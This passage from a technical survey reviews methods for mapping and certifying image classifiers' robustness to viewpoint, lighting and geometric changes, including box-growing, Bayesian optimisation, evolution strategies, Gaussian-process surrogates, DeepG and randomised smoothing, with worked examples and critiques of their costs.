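For two parameters, growing one box with the outer-inner method takes more images than the roughly 4,000 that Hamdi and Ghanem needed for a complete map at 3° spacing. For eight parameters, the method takes 41 seconds per box at the assumed rate of 10,000 images per second, while the grid would take 3.5 million years. For 20, it takes almost two days per starting point.

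The comparison with a fine grid makes the method look better than it is. For up to four parameters, a grid with ten values per parameter takes less computation than one outer-inner box, and it covers the whole space.

Hamdi and Ghanem write that their approach "scales well with increasing dimensionality", but they acknowledge in their supplement that the computation it needs still grows exponentially. They tested it with only one and two parameters, because two-dimensional results are easier to check and draw. Their claim about larger spaces therefore rests on counting corners, and the problems with units and margins suggest that the published algorithm would need changes to work there.

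The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters because each step evaluates every corner of the box, but growing a box doesn't require this. An analyst could instead estimate the mean confidence on each face from random points. With 25 points per face, the standard error is at most 0.1. A box with 20 parameters has 40 faces, so each step of the penalised method would take 1,000 runs instead of about a million.

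In an early version of the paper, Hamdi and Ghanem also estimate how many images it would take to cover an eight-parameter space with boxes. The teapot's azimuth curve has three robust regions, so they assume 3⁸ = 6,561 regions in eight dimensions, with 256 starting points per region and 128,000 images to grow each box. Their formula gives 2.1 × 10¹¹ images, though they print 8 × 10⁸. The smaller number is closer to what the assumptions imply, because the analyst can discard a starting point in a failing area after one image. At the assumed rate, 8 × 10⁸ images would take about a day. But they are guessing that regions multiply in this way, and the result would be a list of 6,561 boxes.

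### What the corners miss

With one parameter, the ends of the growing interval move across the whole range it comes to enclose in steps of about 0.1°, so they will land in any trap wider than that. With two parameters, the four corners of an evenly growing box move along its diagonals, and only points on those diagonals are tested.

Suppose the algorithm starts at azimuth 90° and elevation 40°, and the classifier has a trap where it fails at every view within 5° of azimuth 110° and elevation 40°. A box that grows to 60° in both directions encloses the trap. But no corner comes within 14° of the trap's centre as the box grows, so the algorithm does not detect it.

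The outer-inner method may also miss a small trap on a diagonal. When the box is 60° wide and the confidence is high, the method moves each side by about 5.4° per step, so a corner can skip past the trap.

Hamdi and Ghanem correctly argue that limiting the slope of f also limits the trapezoid rule's error, but this bound is too loose to help with sharp failures. If the slope is at most s per degree, the estimated mean along an edge of length r can be wrong by up to sr/4. If the confidence can drop from 1 to 0 within 4°, s is 0.25 and the bound reaches 1 for a 16° edge, so two confident corners on a longer edge guarantee nothing about the views between them.

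After growing the box, the analyst can check for failures inside it by testing 300 random settings. If none fails, failures fill less than about 1% of the box, with 95% confidence. The analyst can also use the sample to estimate the mean and variance, and so check whether the box meets the definition of a robust region. For two parameters, this adds less than 5% to the computation the outer-inner method needs. The test could still miss a failure region smaller than 1% of the box.

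Boxes also fit many regions badly. If the classifier recognises the teapot in a round patch, the largest square inside the patch covers 64% of it. In eight dimensions, the largest cube inside a ball covers only 1.5% of it. Boxes fit slanted regions badly even in two dimensions. Suppose recognition depends on the camera and the lamp moving together, and the robust region is a diagonal strip 20° wide and 100° long. No box inside the strip covers more than about a tenth of it.

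The method also affects the shape of the boxes. Hamdi and Ghanem note that most of their boxes are squares when measured in degrees. The updates tend to produce squares because each dimension grows at a rate proportional to the length of the other, so the shorter one catches up. A square is therefore weak evidence that the classifier tolerates equal changes in azimuth and elevation.

### The Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio

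Hamdi and Ghanem turn the boxes into a score for comparing networks, the Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio. For class z, it is the average volume of the box over starting points and shapes, divided by the volume of the whole parameter space Ω:

$$\mathrm{SRVR}_z = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u}_0, \mathbf{S}_z}\left[\mathrm{Vol}(\mathbb{D})\right]}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Omega)}$$

They calculated it for the 100 shapes in their two-parameter maps, whose ten classes are aeroplane, bathtub, bench, bottle, chair, cup, piano, rifle, vase and toilet. The table puts the averages beside each network's error on ImageNet photographs under the strict rule:

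| Network | Volume ratio | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

The ratio is higher when a network's successes form one large region than when the same share of the map is split into smaller ones. With random starting points and boxes that filled each robust region exactly, a network with one region covering 60% of the space would score 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, because 40% of the starts would produce no box. A network with two separate regions covering 30% each would score 18%, although it would recognise the object in just as many views. An analyst may want a measure that favours large regions, but a score twice as high doesn't mean that a network succeeds twice as often.

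The practical maximum is also well below 100%. The map is 360° wide and 100° high, so a square inside it can cover at most 28%.

Hamdi and Ghanem say that the comparison between networks matters, not the absolute values, which depend on the chosen ranges and shapes. They attribute InceptionV3's low ratio to its sharp drops in confidence, which violate the definition of a robust region. But the updates never check whether the region meets that definition, and the corners miss many of the drops. The explanation could still be right if enough corners happened to land in a drop.

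The screening of shapes may also have favoured ResNet50, since the supplement says that this network had to recognise every shape. ResNet50's ratio stands apart from those of the other three networks, which are between 7.92% and 9.72%. Either a real advantage or the screening could explain this difference.

Each ratio is also an average over the three methods, which Hamdi and Ghanem used as a middle estimate because the methods found different regions. The averages don't show whether all three methods rank the networks in the same order. The formula uses random starting points, but every shape was given the same four, so a network with a weakness near one of them could lose a quarter of its score. The published table gives one average per network and no measure of how much the results vary between shapes.

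With two parameters, the boxes weren't necessary. At 800 steps, the three methods together take 12,800 runs per start, or about 20 million for four networks, 100 shapes and four starts. The complete maps took 1.6 million runs. A program could measure the robust regions directly on those maps by grouping neighbouring successful cells, and could count traps by grouping wrong ones. It would find regions of any shape and detect every trap that contained a grid point. Comparing these regions with the boxes would also test the growing algorithms in the one setting where the answer is known. Hamdi and Ghanem did this check visually by drawing the boxes over ResNet50's map of a bathtub.

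On the azimuth curve, both outer-inner methods reached the same bounds from 120 as from 140, and from 290 as from 310. This is some evidence that the result depended little on where in a region the growth began.

### The code and its reception

KAUST, the Saudi university where both researchers worked, announced that Hamdi had won a best paper award, presumably for this paper. The award came from a workshop on adversarial robustness at the 2020 European Conference on Computer Vision.

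The code is public, but few people seem to have built on it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its last update to August 2020 and lists seven GitHub stars (bookmarks) and one fork (a copy made to work on). The later viewpoint studies by Dong and colleagues and by Singhal and colleagues measured accuracy over searched or sampled views instead of growing boxes.

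## Adaptive search, surrogate models and certified bounds

The box-growing method of Hamdi and Ghanem describes the region around one setting where the classifier succeeds. Other methods address narrower questions than the full map. In a search, the analyst tries to find any setting at which the classifier fails. A surrogate model is a low-compute statistical model that estimates the boundary between success and failure from a limited number of runs. Certification proves that the classifier does not fail at any setting in a range, including those between grid points.

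### Bayesian optimisation and a learned examiner

Bayesian optimisation uses every earlier result to choose the next test:

1. Run the classifier at a few random settings.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that gives every untested setting a predicted confidence μ(**u**) and a standard deviation σ(**u**). Nearby results influence the prediction most, and σ grows with distance from the tested settings.
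3. Test the setting with the lowest plausible confidence, which is the one that minimises μ(**u**) − κσ(**u**). The constant κ controls how much the search favours unexplored areas over areas that already look bad.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, applied this to rendered ShapeNet objects. Of the twelve parameters that describe each scene, they fixed the sun's three rotation angles at random and searched the other nine, which set the sun's strength, the strength, distance and direction of a second lamp, and the camera's distance, direction and tilt. They trained the classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet34, on ten renders of each object. They then examined one validation object from each of the 55 classes, choosing the one that the classifier recognised with the highest score.

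Their second search method used reinforcement learning. A small network picks the nine values one after another, with 100 options for each, and training makes the choices that lowered the classifier's confidence more likely. A grid with the same options has 10¹⁸ points. Each search ran for 500 iterations per object. The table gives the average confidence in the correct class:

| Classifier | Search | Start | 100 iterations | 300 | 500 |
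|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |

Bayesian optimisation made faster progress at first, but reinforcement learning ended much lower. The comparison is probably unfair to Bayesian optimisation. Reinforcement learning used batches of 32, so if each iteration rendered a full batch, it used 16,000 images per object, while Bayesian optimisation used about 500. The procedure as printed also scores the last setting tested rather than the worst one found. Bayesian optimisation sometimes tests a setting only because it is unexplored, so its last result can be well above its lowest.

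Shu and colleagues also checked whether a search would find a weakness they had planted. They trained a ResNet34 only on views within 30° of the horizontal, then let the search use every elevation from −90° to 90°. The failures for a can formed two large groups, one seen from above and one from below. This was an easy test, because two-thirds of the permitted elevations lay outside the training range, so a handful of random images would have landed there too.

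### Evolution strategies over camera and lighting

An evolution strategy needs no statistical model of the map. It keeps a cloud of candidate settings and moves the cloud towards lower confidence. The best-known version, CMA-ES, works as follows:

1. Centre a multivariate normal distribution on the starting setting.
2. Draw a group of settings, called offspring, from the distribution. Render them and run the classifier.
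3. Rank the offspring by confidence and keep those with the lowest.
4. Move the centre towards the ones kept, and stretch the distribution along the directions in which they lie. Return to step 2.

Suppose the centre is at azimuth 120° and elevation 30°, and the three of six offspring with the lowest confidence are at (114°, 36°), (117°, 34°) and (125°, 33°). With equal weights, the new centre is at about (118.7°, 34.3°). The next offspring will spread more widely along the directions that lowered the confidence. The method uses only the ranking of the offspring, so it works even when the gradient can't be calculated.

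Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used CMA-ES to search for classification errors in scenes with ten camera parameters: three each for the camera's position, the point it faces and its upward direction, and one for its field of view. Each scene also had one to four lamps with 11 parameters each, for a total of up to 54, though they searched the camera and the lighting separately. Each search began at a correctly classified image and stopped at the first error or after 15 rounds. If they kept the usual default of ten offspring per round for ten parameters, a camera search used at most 150 images.

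They had trained all the networks on about half a million renders, with the camera and lighting settings drawn evenly from the same ranges that they later searched. The table puts the share of starting images for which a search found an error beside each network's accuracy on random images of the objects used in training:

| Network | Accuracy on random images | Camera search succeeded | Lighting search succeeded |
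|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| Vision Transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For ResNet18, the camera errors were on average only 1.8% of the parameter range from the start. This closeness is the interesting result, because finding an error somewhere in the space takes no special method. ResNet18 misclassifies a quarter of random images, so a dozen random draws would contain at least one error 97% of the time. The success rates also follow ordinary accuracy almost exactly, so they add little to it. A comparison with random settings drawn equally close to the start would show how much the evolution strategy contributes.

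Missing photographs are a plausible cause of the holes in older maps of ImageNet networks, but these failures occurred even though the training set covered all viewing directions evenly. The training images were still sparse, with 1,000 per object spread over at least 21 parameters.

Madan and colleagues saw no clear pattern when they plotted the settings of the misclassified images. Each plot shows one group of camera parameters, so failures that depend on a combination of groups might not be visible.

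### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

Anyone can check a failure found by a search by rendering the same setting. A search may find no failures because the classifier has none in the range searched, or because the method was poorly suited, the budget was too small or the samples happened to miss them.

No search method is reliably the strongest. On ResNet34, Bayesian optimisation ended with an average confidence of 46%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 13%. Gradient search did worse than ten random draws on rotated photographs, but it beat random search when Alcorn and colleagues started it from a good pose.

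Search results also depend on chance. Madan and colleagues repeated their search ten times on one network, which sorted artificial data with 20 parameters into two classes. On average, the search found an error for 14% of starting points, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. From a single run, one could easily have concluded that the network had almost no errors near the starting points.

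Semantic traps are the hardest case because a search follows declines in confidence, and a narrow trap may have no gradual slope around it. If all the offspring in an evolution strategy score 0.99 or 1.00, ranking them gives almost no information about where the trap lies. The search then has no advantage over random sampling and may do worse, because it returns to areas it has already tested.

An adaptive search targets failures, so the number it finds doesn't show how common they are. Estimating that requires a separate random sample. A search can also start from settings where other models have failed, as in the best of Wan and Wang's sets of 25 tests.

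### Estimating the success boundary

A surrogate model can approximate the map from far fewer points than a grid needs. If the analyst only needs to know where the classifier succeeds, most of the map needs little precision. The difference between a confidence of 0.97 and one of 0.99 doesn't matter, for example, so runs are more useful near the boundary between success and failure. Locating this boundary is called level-set estimation, and Gotovos and colleagues published a widely used algorithm for it in 2013.

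The algorithm needs the prediction and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process. Let m be the average confidence that the analyst expects before any tests, s the expected spread around it, and ℓ the length scale, the distance over which scores stay similar. A common choice for the correlation between the scores at two settings a distance d apart is

$$\rho(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

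Write **R** for the correlations among the tested settings, **r** for their correlations with a new setting **u**, and **y** for the measured confidences. Then

$$\mu(\mathbf{u}) = m + \mathbf{r}^\top \mathbf{R}^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(\mathbf{u}) = s^2\left(1 - \mathbf{r}^\top \mathbf{R}^{-1}\mathbf{r}\right)$$

Take an invented teapot seen from nine azimuths, 10° apart, from 0° to 80°. The classifier has a confidence of 0.95 at 0°, 0.90 at 40° and 0.15 at 80°. With m = 0.5, s = 0.3 and ℓ = 20°, the model gives these values for the other six azimuths, where the limits are two standard deviations from the prediction:

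| | 10° | 20° | 30° | 50° | 60° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Lower limit | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Upper limit | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

(The limits can pass 1 because the model doesn't include the fact that a confidence can't.)

If the boundary is a confidence of 0.5, the algorithm marks 10°, 20° and 30° as successes because their lower limits are above it. It leaves the other three angles undecided and tests 60°, whose limits extend furthest on both sides of the boundary. Bayesian optimisation would use the same model to test 70°, where the lower limit is lowest, because it aims to find the worst failure.

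Suppose the confidence at 60° is 0.70. The limits become 0.79 to 0.95 at 50° and 0.33 to 0.49 at 70°. Four runs have now sorted all nine azimuths, and the boundary lies between 60° and 70°.

An analyst can find the exact boundary between correct and incorrect classifications by modelling the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which is 0 at the boundary. A confidence of 0.5 doesn't always mark this boundary. Correctness itself is a poor quantity to model because it jumps between two values, and *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that the Gaussian-process approach applies when the modelled quantity is at least continuous.

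The algorithm also needs a rule for when to stop, which is the subject of *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025). A guarantee that relies on the Gaussian process's bounds holds only if the model's assumptions about the map are correct.

### Where the surrogate goes wrong

The length scale is the assumption that matters most for traps. Suppose the classifier in the teapot example fails between 18° and 22°, with a confidence of 0.05 at 20°. After three tests, the surrogate model's lower limit at 20° is already 0.62, so the algorithm marks that angle as a success and never tests it.

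*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* describes a simpler rule that might have found the trap. It always tests the setting with the greatest uncertainty and ignores the boundary. In the example, 20° and 60° are tied under this rule. Because the uncertainty depends only on where the tests are, not their results, the rule spreads the tests out much as a grid would. It finds more surprises but uses more runs far from the boundary.

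The analyst could also lower ℓ to 2°. Then a test gives almost no information about a view 10° away, and the prediction at all six untested azimuths is about 0.5, with limits from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the analyst can't use the model to skip any of them. Estimating ℓ from the data doesn't solve the problem, because a few widely spaced tests that all miss the trap will make the map look smooth and the estimate of ℓ long.

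More parameters cause a similar loss. Suppose each parameter's range is five length scales long and the analyst wants one test per length scale. Two parameters need 25 tests, and eight need 390,625. A standard Gaussian process stores the correlation between every pair of tests, which takes about 1.2 terabytes for 390,625 tests, and its computation time grows with the cube of the number of tests. Shu and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation becomes computationally intensive in long runs.

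Testing only near the boundary still takes many tests when there are many parameters. The boundary is a point on a one-parameter curve, a line on a two-parameter heat map, and a seven-dimensional surface in an eight-parameter space. With ten values for each of the eight parameters, a flat boundary straight across the grid passes through 10 million of the 100 million cells.

Shu and colleagues fit a Gaussian process over nine parameters, but they used it to search for failures rather than to estimate the map. Bahr and colleagues used a polynomial to describe how the weld classifier's score varies over the whole space, but it covered only three parameters. Surrogates are most useful when there are few parameters, each run is slow or expensive, and the map is smooth. With a slow renderer or a large commercial model, they can save time or money even on a map over azimuth and elevation.

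### Feature maps filled by evolution

*DeepHyperion* (2021) combines a search with a map. Its axes are features that a person can name and a program can measure in the finished input, such as the boldness of a handwritten digit and how broken its lines are. The method fills the map with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm by Mouret and Clune:

1. Divide the feature space into cells.
2. Create a set of starting inputs, measure their features and run the classifier on each.
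3. Keep one input per cell, the one that comes closest to causing a misclassification or causes the worst one.
4. Alter one of the stored inputs slightly, measure its features again and place it in the matching cell if it is worse than the input already there. Repeat until the budget runs out.

DeepHyperion's output looks like a heat map, but each cell shows the worst input that the program found with those features, so the classifier may be right on thousands of other inputs that belong in a cell with a bad result. A semantic map made from a grid instead shows the result at one setting in each cell, and a partial dependence map shows an average. An empty cell in DeepHyperion's map may mean that the combination of features is impossible or that the program didn't reach it.

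The same algorithm could help with the eight-parameter teapot. The analyst would divide azimuth and elevation into a grid of 36 × 10 cells, and the program would vary all eight parameters to search for the lowest confidence in each cell. At an average of 100 tests per cell, the map would take 36,000 images. This would be an adaptive version of printing the lowest confidence beside the average, and it could show which viewpoints are vulnerable under some lighting or distance.

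Each cell still depends on a search over the other six parameters, so a good result means only that about 100 tests found nothing worse. Adding axes helps only up to a point, because the number of cells multiplies with each one, as it does in a grid.

### Proving that a range contains no failure

To certify a range of rotation angles, a program must account for infinitely many images. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) solves this with a system called DeepG, which encloses all the rotated images in a slightly larger set that is simple enough for a separate verifier program to analyse.

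They give an example with a single pixel as an image turns from 0 to π/4 radians, or 45°. The program first calculates the pixel's value at five angles:

| Angle in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

It then finds the straight line, 1.07 − 0.90φ, that lies as close as possible below these points. This line is not yet a valid lower limit, because it gives 1.07 at φ = 0 and no pixel value can exceed 1.

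To correct the line, the program bounds how far the line can rise above the true curve anywhere in the interval. It divides the interval into pieces, calculates the gap at the centre of each piece and adds the most the gap could change between there and the edge. In this example, the bound is 0.10, so the program lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ. It finds an upper line in the same way and repeats the process for every pixel.

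This step uses the same kind of slope limit as the guarantee for grids. The analyst rarely knows the slope of a classifier's confidence, but the slope of a pixel's value follows from the formulas for rotation and interpolation, so the program can calculate a safe limit on it.

The verifier then carries the limits through the network layer by layer to get a lowest possible score for the correct class and a highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class's lowest score is greater than every other class's highest score, the classifier is right at every angle in the interval.

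Lines work better than fixed ranges because they record how the pixels change together. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y from two pixel values, and as the image rotates, x rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while y rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the two ranges are treated separately, the result can be anything from 0.5 to 1.1. If both pixels follow straight lines in the angle, the result only runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The fixed ranges give a wider interval because they include pixel combinations that the rotation never produces, and this excess width grows through the layers.

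*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) presents a different design, Semantify-NN, which adds layers in front of the classifier to carry out the semantic change. Verifiers built for small pixel changes can then handle semantic changes too. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) explain that Semantify-NN approximates each operation in the transformation separately, which often gives loose bounds.

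### What DeepG could certify

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on small networks and 100 images per data set, leaving out images that the network misclassified without any change. They also tried 100 random transformations of each image as an attack. The table gives results for six of their tests:

| Data set and ranges | Parameters | Attack succeeded | Certified with fixed ranges | Certified with DeepG |
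|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation ±30° | 1 | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST: shift ±2 pixels in both directions | 2 | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST: rotation ±5°, scale ±5%, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| MNIST: rotation ±2°, scale ±2%, shear ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 5 | 0% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±10° | 1 | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±1°, scale ±1%, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 4 | 3.8% | 0% | 54.4% |

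For the shifted MNIST digits, the attack found errors in 1% of the images and DeepG certified 77%. The remaining 22% are undecided. Each may have an error that 100 random shifts missed, or it may have none and the bounds were too loose to prove it.

The tests with the most parameters varied five at once, but over ranges too small to notice, such as a rotation of 2° combined with a brightness change of a thousandth. With four parameters and wider but still small ranges of 5° or 5%, the certified share fell to 34%.

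The networks had also been trained on transformed images and on images with adversarial pixel noise. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, DeepG certified 77% of the MNIST images for a network with this training, but only 12% for one with ordinary training. Random shifts caused errors in the ordinary network on 52% of the images, so many of the failed certifications reflected real errors, but the other 36% were neither certified nor shown to fail. An analyst who wants to certify an existing classifier will usually be working with an ordinarily trained network.

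### Splitting the range

Limits are tighter over a short interval than over a long one. The program therefore splits the range, analyses each part and joins the results. It can certify the range from −30° to 30° by certifying each one-degree interval within it. An interval that contains a true failure can never pass, so further splitting narrows down where the failure is.

Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, finds the same kind of lines as DeepG but calculates them for all pixels at once on a graphics processor. For MNIST rotations of up to 30° either way, using 60 intervals of 1° instead of ten of 6° raised the share of images it certified from 86% to 98%. The network's ordinary accuracy was also 98%, so no image was left undecided. This took 0.40 seconds per image, against 211 seconds for DeepG on an ordinary processor.

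Larger images remain difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5° in either direction. The network, which had no special training against rotation, classified 59% of the unrotated images correctly. The analysis divided the rotation range into 500 intervals of 0.02° and took 3.73 seconds per image.

Splitting multiplies the work with every added parameter. If each one needs 500 intervals and each part takes as long as it does now, the cost for one TinyImageNet image is:

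| Parameters | Parts to certify | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.7 seconds |
| 2 | 250,000 | 31 minutes |
| 3 | 125 million | 11 days |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁰ | 15 years |

A program can save time by splitting only the parts of the parameter space it can't certify yet, but it saves little if most of the space needs fine splitting. The number of points checked inside each part also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Super-DeepG divides each part into Nᵈ smaller cells to correct the bounds for d parameters.

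Cohen and colleagues' tests vary at most two parameters, the horizontal and vertical shift of MNIST digits by up to one pixel. Progress since 2019 has mostly made certification faster and extended it to larger images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2024) replaces each straight limit with several joined pieces, making it more precise but slower. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes the first deterministic method to go beyond CIFAR-10, but its speed depends partly on training the network to suit it. On a CIFAR-10 network without that training, the method's certified share stopped rising at 23%, while Super-DeepG's reached 65%.

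These systems certify changes within the picture plane, which have simple formulas. To certify a classifier's output for a teapot across azimuths, a program would need equally reliable bounds on how every pixel of a render changes as the camera moves, including pixels where one part of the teapot suddenly hides another.

### Shortcuts that rely on estimated slopes

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) uses a Hilbert curve to turn several parameters into one. The curve winds through the whole space and comes as close as desired to every point, so the program only has to find the lowest value along it.

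The curve rearranges the points without reducing their number. If the function has a limited slope in the original n-parameter space, then along the curve

$$|f(s) - f(t)| \le H\,|s - t|^{1/n}$$

where s and t are positions on the line and H is a constant. To guarantee a change of less than e between neighbouring tests, their spacing can be at most (e/H)ⁿ, so the worst-case number of tests still grows exponentially. The practical gain comes from skipping parts of the line where the lower limit is already high enough.

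The method estimates H during the search, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it might settle on a local minimum and wrongly report that the network is robust. Cohen and colleagues therefore exclude it from the deterministic methods.

In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) look for the worst combination of transformations while treating the classifier as a black box. Their program, GeoRobust, works at a much larger scale than DeepG. It takes a few seconds on average for ResNet50 on ImageNet, and they applied it to 18 ImageNet classifiers. Networks with more weights tended to be more robust, and extra depth helped more than extra width. However, a black-box method can guarantee the worst case only with some assumption about the classifier's slope.

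### Guarantees that hold with high probability

A deterministic certificate has no exceptions if the software is correct. Randomised smoothing gives a weaker kind of guarantee but scales better. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which makes many randomly altered copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each and returns the most common answer. *TSS* (2020) applies this idea to semantic transformations.

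Brightness is a simple case, because two changes in brightness add up to a single larger one, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. Suppose the random changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and the original classifier answers "teapot" for a share p of them, with p above one half. Then the smoothed classifier also answers "teapot" for every fixed change in brightness smaller than

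$$r = \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With τ = 0.1 and p = 0.90, r is 0.128 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The result holds at every brightness in that range because a small change in brightness can shift the distribution of random copies only slightly, so the range does not have to be split into intervals.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the analyst has to estimate p from samples. If the classifier labels 9,100 of 10,000 copies "teapot", p is at least 0.90 with about 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is invalid. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) treats this as undesirable and leaves probabilistic methods out of its comparison.

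Rotation takes more work because interpolation makes a 10° turn followed by a 5° turn slightly different from a single 15° turn, and the proof has to account for the difference.

For parameters that add up exactly, the number of samples needn't grow with n. Once the analyst has scaled the parameters to the same random spread, the formula then gives the radius of a ball in the parameter space. In eight dimensions, a ball fills only 1.6% of the smallest box that contains it, so the certificate leaves most combinations of parameter values in that box uncovered.

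The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If 1% of the random copies fall in a semantic trap of the original classifier, the other 99% decide the majority vote, so the smoothed classifier can be right inside the trap. The original classifier still fails there, and its semantic map is unchanged. Smoothing is useful to someone who will deploy the smoothed version and can run the original thousands of times per image.
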